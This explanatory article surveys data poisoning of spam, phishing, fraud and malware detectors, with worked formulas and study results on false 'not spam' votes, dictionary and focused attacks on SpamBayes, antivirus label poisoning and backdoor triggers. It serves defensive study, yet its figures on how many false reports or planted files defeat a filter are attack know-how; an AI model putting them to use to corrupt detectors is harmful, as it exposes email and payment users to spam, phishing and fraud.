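# Data poisoning and skewed training data in spam, phishing and fraud detection, and the case for anomaly detection

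## How spam, phishing and fraud detectors learn, and where an attacker can reach them

Spam filters, phishing detectors and payment-fraud systems all look for attacks in a stream of messages or payments. Spam is unsolicited bulk email. A phishing message impersonates a trusted sender, such as a bank or an employer, to get passwords or money. Fraud here mostly means payments that a criminal makes with someone else's card or account. Specialists used to write the detection rules by hand, and many systems still use such rules, but since the late 1990s models that learn from past examples have taken over much of the work. These models adapt faster than hand-written rules when attackers change their methods.

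Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained detector errs in the attacker's favour. Skewed training data, which does not represent the cases the detector will handle in use, can also cause errors without any attacker. One proposed solution is to train a detector only on normal behaviour, without examples of attacks. How much this helps depends on how each kind of detector learns and who supplies its data.

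### Learning from labelled examples

A supervised classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes. Each example in its training set is a past case with a list of features (measurable properties, such as the words in a message or the amount of a payment) and a label, the class recorded for it, such as "spam" or "legitimate". A simple spam filter counts how often each word appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and gives a high score to a new message full of words that were more common in spam.

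More elaborate models combine features in ways that no person would write down, but the fitting follows the same logic. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, express it as a minimisation. From a family of candidate classifiers f, the training procedure picks the one with the smallest value of

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The sum runs over all training examples, where x is an example's features and y is its label. The loss ℓ is a penalty for getting that example wrong, ρ is a penalty on complicated classifiers, and λ sets how much complexity counts. A planted example counts as much as a legitimate one because the formula doesn't account for who supplied an example or why. The procedure also assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as the training cases, which statisticians call stationarity, and attackers have an incentive to violate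 that assumption.

A trained classifier usually outputs a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the system acts. Microsoft's email service, for example, blocks a message as spam if its "spam confidence level" meets or exceeds the threshold in the customer's anti-spam policy (Microsoft, *Submission result definitions in Exchange Online Protection and Defender for Office 365*). Card payments go through more stages. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. The terminal checks the PIN and the balance, and hand-written rules block requests that are plainly fraudulent. Further hand-written rules then score each remaining payment (one illustrative rule gives a fraud score of 0.95 if the card's previous payment came from another continent less than an hour earlier), and a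 classifier estimates the probability that it is fraudulent. The riskiest payments go to investigators, who phone the cardholder and record the answer as a label.

Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, so in the model of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues the threshold is set to flag the k riskiest payments, where k is the number the team can handle. Some recent systems save time by asking the cardholder directly about the highest-scoring payments, for instance by text message, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*.

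A classifier also becomes less accurate over time because customers change their habits and criminals change their methods, a process researchers call concept drift. The operator therefore has to retrain it on newer examples, and the card system above does so once a day, after the day's labels have come in. Retraining also gives an attacker regular chances to influence the detector, since today's messages and payments may be in tomorrow's training set. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) observed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that continuous training makes such attacks easier, and that defenders may struggle to notice a gradual one.

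### Learning what normal looks like

An anomaly detector learns a model of normal behaviour, called its baseline, and flags what deviates from it. The idea goes back to work on computer intrusions in the 1980s. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes it as treating everything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect.

If a cardholder's payments average 40 euros with a standard deviation of 15, a simple detector stores those two numbers as the baseline and scores each new payment by its distance from the average in standard deviations. A payment of 55 euros scores 1, and a payment of 400 euros scores 24. A threshold on the score then works as it does for a classifier. For a company's email, the baseline might cover who normally writes to whom and from which domains, so that an invoice with a familiar supplier's name but an unfamiliar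 address stands out.

None of this requires labeled attacks. But the operator has to assume that nearly all the past activity in the training data was legitimate, because the detector treats whatever is in there as normal. The malicious share of the data is called its contamination, and operators can rarely be certain it is zero. The baseline also needs regular updates because habits change.

Real systems can combine supervised classification with the comparisons to past behaviour used in anomaly detection. The card-fraud classifier of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues uses features that compare each purchase with the cardholder's own record, including average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of earlier purchases. This lets it catch a payment that looks normal by itself but is unusual for that person. It is still a supervised classifier, because it learned from labelled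 frauds how much weight to give these differences.

### Counting the mistakes

Both kinds of detector have a false positive rate, the share of legitimate cases they flag, and a false negative rate, the share of attacks they miss. For the person who handles the alerts, the share that are real attacks is the precision. It can't be calculated from those two rates alone because it also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks.

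Suppose 100,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are phishing. The detector catches 99% of the phishing and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate mail.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The base rate is 0.1%, and the two error rates are 1% each. Yet of 1,098 flagged messages only 99 are phishing, a precision of 9%. With b for the base rate, d for the share of attacks detected and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is

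precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching all 100 phishing messages would raise precision only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. On a mail stream in which half the messages are spam, the original detector has a precision of 99%.

Axelsson worked through a harsher case, a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion, about two thirds of its alarms would be genuine at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be at 1 in 1,000. He assumed the figures for the installation, but the same arithmetic applies wherever attacks are rare, as card fraud and targeted phishing are.

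Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, so no setting eliminates both. The burden that false alarms place on people usually limits the choice. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may ignore further alerts after too many false ones. Axelsson, drawing on studies of operators in power stations and factories, thought that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. An attacker can exploit this too, and flooding a detector with false positives may do as much damage as evading it.

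### Poisoning and evasion

The two main ways of attacking a detector differ in timing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. Evasion means changing an attack so that an already trained detector misses it, without touching the training data. For example, a spammer might misspell a telltale word. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Most of the attempts used crude methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

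Poisoning changes the detector, so its effects last until someone cleans the data and retrains. In label flipping, the attacker gets wrongly labelled examples into the training data. Attackers often cannot control the labels, and then they have to craft examples that harm the detector even when correctly labelled, which Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning. Backdoor attacks involve both training and deployment. The attacker plants training examples that carry a distinctive pattern, then adds the same pattern to the real attack so that the detector fails to flag it.

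In 1993 Kearns and Li proved a worst-case limit on how much poisoned training data a learner can tolerate. As Barreno and colleagues summarise it, if an attacker has complete control over a fraction β of the training examples, and β is at least ε/(1 + ε), then in general no learning procedure can guarantee an error rate of ε or lower. An attacker who controls just under 1% of the examples can therefore rule out a guarantee of 1% error. Real attackers usually have less freedom than the theorem assumes, so it is of little use for judging any particular spam filter. It does show that, in the worst case, a small share of bad data can do more than negligible harm.

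Many researchers classify attacks in more detail using the taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006 and developed further in *The security of machine learning*. It sorts attacks along three axes.

Influence describes whether an attack affects the detector's training. A causative attack does, while an exploratory attack leaves the trained detector unchanged. In the paper's example, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first mails out a harmless message made of the same words: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two apart. If the operator retrains it with the harmless message labeled as legitimate, the advertisement may later pass. This attack is causative, whereas disguising the word "watch" during the campaign would be exploratory.

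The next axis is the kind of damage an attack does. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the detector, as the watch seller hopes to do. An availability attack makes the detector unusable, usually by causing false positives. For example, an attacker might send spam padded with words from ordinary business mail, so that the retrained filter associates those words with spam and blocks real correspondence. The 2006 version of the taxonomy defined availability attacks more broadly, as causing so many errors, whether false positives or false negatives, that the system becomes useless.

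Specificity, the last axis, runs from targeted to indiscriminate. The attacker could pad the spam with words expected in one particular message, to block only that message, or with common words, to block as much legitimate mail as possible. Barreno and colleagues treat this axis as a spectrum.

The axes are independent, which makes eight combinations, and some of them have little to do with fooling a classifier. In an exploratory availability attack on email, for instance, the attacker sends a spam campaign with the victim's address in the "From" line, and the resulting bounces, vacation replies and angry answers flood the victim's inbox, although none of them is technically spam. Data poisoning covers the causative half of the taxonomy, and evasion covers exploratory attacks on integrity.

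### Where the training data comes from

A causative attack only works if the attacker's material actually gets into the training set, and in the watch example it has to get there before the campaign starts. The routes in depend on where the operator collects examples:

- Users report messages, and Gmail's filters learn when someone marks an email as spam or signals that they want a sender's mail, according to Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*; attackers can open accounts and click the same buttons.
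- Analysts judge cases by hand, and Microsoft has automated and human graders check what customers submit before it updates its filters, because trusting every submission could be "a critical security loophole".
- Shared threat feeds pool samples from many organisations, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can submit files to such platforms, where anti-virus signatures or other outside methods supply the label.
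- Traps are email addresses that no real person uses, so the operator treats whatever arrives there as spam.
- Confirmed fraud claims reach merchants as chargebacks, payments that the bank reverses after a cardholder's complaint; they often come late, and *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) adds that not every online merchant has investigators who could supply labels sooner.
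- The detector's own past decisions shape the labels as well, since investigators mainly look at payments that it flagged, and in the system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues a payment that nobody disputes for long enough enters the training set as genuine.

Because labels arrive late, a retrained model may be learning from last month's fraud. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a workaround in which one model is trained on investigators' labels and another on the much slower labels from escalated complaints.

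Most of these routes carry labels: a person or program marks a case as good or bad, and the classifier is trained as if the label were correct. An anomaly detector doesn't use spam reports, chargebacks or threat feeds as labels, so a false report can't mislabel its training data. But it still learns from data, and Vassilev and colleagues count data poisoning as a threat to every type of learning. Axelsson also listed a drawback specific to anomaly detection, that an attacker might teach the system to treat the attacker's activity as normal.

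## False labels from user reports, votes and shared feeds

When outsiders supply the labels for a spam filter's training data, a spammer can get an advertisement into the training set falsely marked "not spam". This is called label flipping. It differs from planting harmless messages to mislead the filter, because those messages are labelled correctly. Label flipping takes little effort because the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. A spammer with a thousand accounts can use the same button that readers use to move a newsletter out of the junk folder.

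Gmail's early design gave users' "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" clicks a lot of weight. *The War Against Spam*, an early Google paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail gave each sending address and domain a reputation based on how much spam it sent, judged partly from these clicks. Gmail immediately labelled mail from the worst sources as spam. The clicks also helped to train the classification rules, so one false "Not Spam" click could both improve a spammer's reputation and corrupt the training data.

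Honest users cast few votes, because they report only the filter's mistakes, many never report anything, and a large number hardly ever look in their spam folder. Taylor and colleagues warned that if fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam reported it, most of the copies could enter the training data as legitimate mail, even if no attacker voted. Each false vote also counts for more when honest votes are scarce. Spammers could get accounts easily. Their programs opened thousands of them and got past CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles meant to keep programs out, by passing the images to people. Some of these people were paid, and others solved the puzzles while trying to reach another website, without knowing they were helping spammers.

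### What a block of false reports does at the next retraining

Consider a filter that sorts messages into groups by their features, works out what share of each group was spam in the training data, and blocks a group if that share is at least a threshold t. A decision tree works roughly like this. One group might be loan offers from newly registered domains, with s = 400 examples labelled spam and h = 20 labelled legitimate. The group's score is 400/420, or 95%. Now the attacker adds m false "not spam" reports, and after retraining the score is

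s / (s + h + m)

The filter stops blocking the group once m exceeds s(1 − t)/t − h. That takes 381 false reports at a threshold of 50%, but only 25 at 90%, since 400/445 is just under 90%. Operators choose high thresholds to avoid losing legitimate mail, which means spammers need fewer false reports to get their mail through.

The formula does not include the size of the whole training set, so its result is the same for a hundred thousand messages or a hundred million, as long as only 420 of them resemble the attacker's mail. In a large training set, the 25 false reports might be far too small a share of the data to affect the filter's overall accuracy, which is the figure an operator is most likely to check before deploying a new version.

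Most classifiers follow their training labels less literally than this one. The penalty on complicated models discourages a classifier from making an exception for a few odd examples, so the attacker may need more false reports. But this smoothing also spreads the damage to other people's spam. A linear classifier gives each feature a single weight, so false reports that loan spam is legitimate lower the weights of "loan" and of new domains in every message that has them.

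Honest reports move the boundary back. Once the loan offers reach inboxes, some recipients mark them as spam, which raises s, and the next retraining may restore the block. But at a 90% threshold, it takes nine honest spam reports to cancel one false "not spam" report. The attacker can also vote on copies still in the spam folder, where few honest users will see them.

### Spammers who voted for their own mail

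In June 2010 Microsoft sued the spammer Boris Mizhen and others in federal court in Seattle under the CAN-SPAM Act, the US law on commercial email. According to Microsoft (2010), the defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand, so that the filter would let more of it in. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Scarrow (2010), then Microsoft's general manager of safety services, counted the scheme among the largest spam attacks Hotmail had ever faced. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*, Microsoft also alleged in its complaint that DeCaptcher.com, a CAPTCHA-solving service, played a role.

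Microsoft had already sued Mizhen in 2003 over spam to Hotmail, and he settled by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop, according to Virus Bulletin (2010). When the new campaign drew complaints, one of his associates replied that the messages could not be spam, since many users had moved them from their junk folders to their inboxes. If Microsoft was right, those users were Mizhen's own accounts, and the false votes helped him answer complaints as well as get more messages delivered. This account is Microsoft's side of a lawsuit.

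Newly opened accounts may be easier to spot because they have no history, so spammers can vote from accounts that belong to real people instead. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found that spammers were using bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These false votes kept the spammers' sending addresses in use for longer. The researchers' detector, which clusters accounts, identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They reported that it was nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods, which looked for accounts that sent spam.

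Many of the 1.1 million flagged accounts may not have been hijacked, despite the low false positive rate. At 0.17%, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them, and one with 500 million would wrongly flag 850,000. Even so, this provider plainly had vote gaming on a large scale.

Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported "massive amounts of spam emails as not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large attempts of this kind on the Gmail filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He calls the method model skewing, and his advice includes capping how many examples one user can contribute and testing each new model on a curated set of messages. The repeated attempts are good evidence that spammers thought the attack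 worth repeating, but he gives no figure for how much extra spam got through, so they are weaker evidence that it worked against a provider that was watching for it.

### Getting good things blocked

People also file false reports to get legitimate users or content punished, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. In 2017, for instance, a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to drag down the CNN app's rating in Apple's and Google's app stores. Bursztein also found a black-market post that discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. He lists rivalry and revenge as motives, and adds that attackers sometimes promote innocent content with fake likes to cover their tracks or to get the operator to penalise its owner.

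A filter's threshold affects how many false reports it takes to block a rival's newsletter or get spam delivered. If the training data contains 100 copies of a newsletter, all labelled legitimate, a filter with a 90% threshold will start to block it after 900 false spam reports, and one with a 50% threshold after 100. A high threshold therefore protects legitimate senders from false spam reports but makes it easier to get spam delivered by falsely voting it legitimate.

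Taylor and colleagues suggested that a filter might target phishing more aggressively than ordinary advertising, since phishing does victims much more harm. But a lower threshold for phishing would also reduce the number of false reports needed to block a bank's genuine mail. The filter's resistance to false reports also depends on how the operator counts mail that nobody complained about. The 100 legitimate copies exist only if the operator treats that mail as legitimate. If the operator counts only mail that readers have marked as spam or legitimate, a newsletter may have almost no examples in its favour, because few readers bother to confirm a message that is already in their inbox.

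Shared feeds can spread a false label well beyond the service where it originated. PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, relies on volunteers to submit web addresses and vote on them, so it is open to the same kind of abuse as a mail provider's report buttons, and any detector trained on the list can learn its mistakes. Malware feeds can spread false labels too. *AI under Attack*, a 2019 paper by Chistyakov and Andreev of the antivirus company Kaspersky, describes how attackers put features of malware into clean files and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with dozens of antivirus engines. Once one engine wrongly labelled such a file as malicious, others could copy the label, and products around the world might start to block similar clean files.

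### Labels taken from antivirus engines

Developers of malware detectors need labels for hundreds of thousands of files, and often take them from a single antivirus product or the combined verdicts on VirusTotal. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how an attacker can exploit this. In its scenario, the attacker can submit files and see the resulting labels, but knows nothing about the detector that will later be trained on them.

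The attack works because antivirus engines still depend heavily on signatures, short byte patterns known from earlier malware, whereas a learned detector usually uses broad properties of a file, such as its structure or byte statistics. Changing a few bytes can reverse an engine's verdict while hardly altering those properties. Yang and colleagues changed such bytes in malware until the engines passed it, and inserted malware-like bytes into harmless programs until the engines flagged them. They then made slightly different copies of each altered file. A detector trained on these copies learns from a tight cluster of mislabeled examples, so it tends to misjudge the original, unaltered file, whose properties are close to theirs.

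The researchers chose 60 target files, 30 malicious and 30 harmless, that the clean detectors had classified correctly. They planted between 5 and 100 poisoned files for each target in a collection of about 241,000 Windows programs and retrained eight detectors of different designs. The labels came from Microsoft Defender alone in one set of runs and from 13 engines together in the other, where a file counted as harmless only if all 13 passed it. The success rate is the share of the 60 targets that the retrained detectors got wrong in the intended direction, averaged over the eight detectors.

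| Poisoned files per target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

The paper's headline figure of 0.06% is the share of the training data an attacker needs to poison to protect a single piece of malware at the highest dose, but the 92% and 98% averages come from detectors whose training data was 3.7% poisoned. The attack's success also varied widely by detector. With five files per target and Defender's labels, it succeeded on every target against a detector built on file statistics, but on only 23% against one that treats files as images.

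Pooling 13 engines lowered the attack's success rate but did not stop it. At the highest poisoning level, 97% of the malicious targets passed as harmless and 88% of the harmless ones were flagged. Yang and colleagues think the attack worked less well on harmless programs because the team had to insert more bytes to get several engines to flag them, which made the altered copies less like the originals. Ordinary testing would have missed the attack. On clean test files, the average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malware detected, never fell more than 0.15 percentage points below its baseline of 97.4%.

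In a test on the real VirusTotal, the researchers altered 30 harmless programs and raised their detections from none to an average of 26, well above the ten or so at which dataset builders commonly call a file malicious. Thirty malware files dropped from 52 detections to 29, which would still get them labelled as malware. The test therefore showed that an outsider can get good software labelled bad on the live service, but not that malware can get a clean label there. The researchers also placed the poisoned files in the training data themselves. Real dataset builders might discard near-duplicates or check where a file came from, which would let fewer of the planted files through.

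Copied labels can damage a detector even if nobody tampers with the labelling service. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, modelled a developer who labels new files with another classifier's output. Some of the new files are malware modified to evade detection, and those the classifier misses enter the training data labelled as harmless. When these mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, the retrained detector's false negative rate on modified malware rose from 26% to 93%, while its F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996.

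The same modified files improved the detector when they were correctly labeled. In this data set, misses generally fell when at most 10% of the added files were mislabeled and rose when 20% or more were, even when the added files made up only 0.1% of the training data. In a more varied data set, the detector tolerated mislabeling of 20% of the added files, and 30% in some runs. The jump from 26% to 93% probably overstates the usual danger because it comes from the less varied data set. The baseline detector there had learned so narrowly that it found only 28% of the malware in the more varied one.

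### How much harm random flips do

All the attacks so far concentrate false labels on particular messages or files. Many experiments flip labels at random instead, and in theory that should do much less harm. Suppose a share η of all labels is wrong, in both directions alike. If the true probability that a message is spam is p, the training data now give it as

p′ = (1 − 2η)p + η

If labels are flipped at random, a group of messages that is half spam will still have about half its messages labelled spam, so a classifier with enough data and a 50% threshold should keep the same boundary. Higher thresholds are affected more because the flips pull scores towards 50%. With 5% of labels flipped, a group of messages that is 92% spam would score only 87.8% and pass a filter that blocks at 90%. With limited data, a classifier may also fit some of the false labels.

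Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly changed 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels on small pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, with 8,000 training images in each set. Two linear classifiers lost up to 7 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points, even with 20% of its labels wrong. The study also tested a backdoor by stamping a small white square on some training images and labelling them all as one class. The models then assigned at least 97% of test images with the square to that class, while accuracy on ordinary images mostly stayed close to normal. Image sets with ten equally common classes are a gentler test than spam filtering, because random wrong labels are spread over nine classes instead of all falling into one.

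Tests on phishing and fraud data have reported greater harm, but their figures need careful reading. Nowroozi, Jadalla and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees*, flipped 2% to 5% of the labels in six collections of web addresses and reported attack success rates of 50% to 65% against random forests. For one collection, they reported 57% success with 4% of labels flipped and 61% with 5%, but accuracy on that training data was still 96% and 95%. There were about as many errors as flipped labels, which suggests that little of the damage spread to other addresses. Accuracy on training data also cannot show how the detector would handle new phishing pages.

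The sharpest drop in fraud detection comes from Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*. They trained a random forest on a million insurance claims, then flipped 5% of the labels and retrained it. The share of frauds it caught fell from 88% to 47%, precision from 0.79 to 0.38 and accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%, while the false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 2.8%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, cites the drop from 88% to 47% as proof that random flips can cripple fraud detection.

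Kure and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. A detector that catches 47% of frauds and wrongly flags 2.8% of honest claims can have an accuracy of 74.5% only if about 45% of all claims are fraudulent, but the precision before the attack implies a base rate of about 2%. They also describe the attack in two ways, as flipping 5% of fraud labels and as flipping 5% of fraud and non-fraud labels. At a base rate of 2%, flipping 5% of the fraud labels would change 1,000 of the million records, while flipping 5% of all labels would also turn 49,000 honest claims into false examples of fraud, more than twice the number of real ones. The drop to 47% is therefore not a good estimate of what a few false labels would do to a working fraud detector. An attacker would also have little reason to flip labels at random, because 25 well-aimed reports can be enough to unblock a whole category of spam.

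## Correctly labelled messages that mislead a spam filter

Spammers write the spam that a filter learns from, so they can choose words that ruin the filter even if the operator correctly labels every attack message as spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* by attacking SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin used much the same learning method.

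The attack depends on the "contamination assumption" that the attacker can get some messages into the training data. This is easy with email. An operator who retrains on all incoming mail will include whatever the attacker sends. Labelling messages by hand doesn't keep the attack messages out, because they are spam and will be correctly labelled as spam. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes is safer, but an attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

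Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but had little control over its headers, and that every attack message entered the training data as spam. The attack therefore does harm through false positives, in which the filter marks legitimate mail as spam. A spammer benefits if people lose so much legitimate mail that they turn the filter off, and a company bidding for a contract benefits if the customer never sees a rival's offer.

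### How the score of one word changes

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each one a score from 0 (seen only in legitimate mail, or "ham") to 1 (seen only in spam). The raw score of a word w is

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w))

Here N_H and N_S are the numbers of ham and spam messages in the training set, and N_H(w) and N_S(w) are the numbers of those that contain the word w. If the training set has equal numbers of ham and spam messages, the score is the share of messages containing w that were spam.

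In a hypothetical training set of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, a supplier's name appears in 5 ham messages and no spam, while the word "meeting" appears in 500 ham and 50 spam messages. An attacker then sends 100 messages that contain both, and the operator labels them all as spam.

| Word | Ham messages with it | Spam messages with it, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
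| Supplier's name | 5 | 0, then 100 | 0 | 0.95 |
| "meeting" | 500 | 50, then 150 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

"Meeting" still counts in a message's favour, but the supplier's name has become strong evidence of spam. Five attack messages would have been enough to bring the name's score to about 0.5, which is neutral, whereas "meeting" would need 500. The fewer legitimate messages contain a word, the fewer attack messages it takes to shift its score. Ordinary business mail is full of rare words, such as surnames, product names and technical terms. Before the attack, these were also some of the best signs that a message was legitimate, because spammers didn't use them.

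SpamBayes has a safeguard against drawing conclusions from a few messages. It mixes the raw score with a default score x:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how many messages the default score counts as. With illustrative values of x = 0.5 and s = 1, the supplier's name starts at 0.08 instead of 0, but it still reaches 0.95 after the attack. The safeguard fails because N(w) includes the attacker's messages, so it rises from 5 to 105 and the default score has little effect.

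To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of the words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, leaving out any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2, where H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w))

The sum runs over the n chosen words, and χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. S has the same formula with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). High word scores push H towards 1 and S towards 0, so I approaches 1 for spam. By default, SpamBayes labels a message spam if I is above 0.9, ham if I is at most 0.15, and "unsure" in between.

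Suppose a legitimate email has ten words that count toward its spam score, five as rare as the supplier's name and five as common as "meeting". Before the attack, its score is practically 0. After the 100 attack messages, its score is 0.86, and SpamBayes labels it "unsure". If six of the ten words are rare, the score is 0.94 and the email goes to the spam folder.

### From a whole dictionary to a single email

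Adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every word the victim might receive, which in practice means sending a dictionary. Nelson and colleagues call this the dictionary attack. In the focused attack, the attacker expects the victim to receive a particular email and needs only the words of that email.

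They tested both on a public collection of 92,189 emails that combines real mail from the energy company Enron with added spam. For the dictionary attack, they trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One version of the attack used the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 Usenet messages making up about 1% of the training data, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would then gain nothing from the filter. A simulated attack containing every possible word soon made SpamBayes label all legitimate mail as spam.

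The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack's share of the text is much larger. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 Usenet messages hold 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set, and 204 dictionary messages hold 7 times as many. These figures imply that the average ordinary email in the collection had fewer than 300 tokens, while each attack message had 90,000 or more. A simple limit on message length would stop this version of the attack. The researchers expected that a smaller list of the most frequent words would allow shorter messages without much loss of effect, but they didn't test how short the messages could be.

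The focused attack doesn't need such long messages. In each of 20 tests, the researchers started with a clean mailbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and picked a random legitimate email as the target. When they added 300 attack messages and guessed each word of the target with a probability of 30%, SpamBayes no longer recognised 60% of the targets as legitimate. With half the words and 100 attack messages, it misclassified 32%. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

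Partial guesses work because a correct guess raises a word's score a lot, while a missed word's score falls very little. If the 100 attack messages in the earlier example had left out "meeting", the word's score would have fallen only from 0.091 to 0.089. The experiment had only twenty targets, so the exact percentages could easily shift with others. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) argues that an attacker's information determines both which attacks are possible and how well they work. A rival bidder, for example, may know the competitors' names, their products and even the template that bids follow.

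A large mail provider trains on far more than 10,000 messages, but as with false reports, the extra mail only helps if it resembles the mail the attacker is targeting. If a technical term appears in one ham message in a thousand, it will appear in 5,000 out of five million, and a hundred attack messages will barely change its score. The name of a small supplier may still appear in only a handful, so the same hundred messages could change its score much more.

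### Searching for the most damaging example

The SpamBayes formulas are simple enough that an attacker can work out the best attack message by reasoning. For other classifiers, a computer can search for it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) presents such a search for support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them. Only the training examples in or near the margin, or on the wrong side of it, determine where the boundary goes, so one well-placed example can move it.

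The attacker looks for the example x_c whose addition to the training set does the most harm on a separate set of validation examples. The measure of harm is

L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k))

where x_k is a validation example, y_k is its true class (+1 or −1), and f is the classifier after training with x_c included. The search starts with a copy of an example from one class and gives it the label of the other. It retrains the classifier, calculates which small change to the features would raise L most, makes that change, and repeats until L stops rising.

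In the runs Biggio and colleagues show on pairs of handwritten digits, adding one image to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search for that image began with a falsely labelled copy, which had a much smaller effect. Results varied widely between runs, as expected with so few images. The attacker knew both the learning method and the training data, which Biggio and colleagues present as a worst case.

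The attack also assumes control over labels, which, as they note, a spammer may not have. The attacker would then have to turn the ideal feature values into an email that someone could send. Still, the search tended to make the false label less obviously wrong. A 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightened until it resembled a 1, and a 4 labelled as a 0 became rounder.

Classifiers trained on some data sets resist the best known attacks of this kind without any defence. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains this for classifiers that separate the classes with a straight boundary. Its proof covers classes that follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. Such a classifier can resist poisoning if the two classes are far apart, each class is tightly clustered, and the attacker can choose only from a small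 set of possible examples. When there is a wide gap between the classes, a slightly shifted boundary still falls within the gap and misclassifies almost nothing.

The limit on possible examples matters because an extreme example can shift a straight boundary much more than an ordinary one. Biggio and colleagues had to confine their search on linear classifiers because the loss kept growing as the example moved further out. A cap on email length has a similar effect, and would exclude a message containing 98,568 different words.

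A data set that resists general damage can still leave individual cases exposed. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, estimated how many training labels an attacker would have to change to reverse a linear classifier's decision on one chosen case. Across 15 data sets, the average ranged from 1% of the training labels for handwritten digits to 31% for loan applications, and it was more than 20% for Twitter posts. The average for the digits was about 11 labels, but changing two was enough to make the classifier classify one image of a 0 as a 4. These figures are upper estimates, so an attacker might need fewer changes. They also concern false labels, and an attacker limited to correctly labelled examples has less freedom and could well need more of them.

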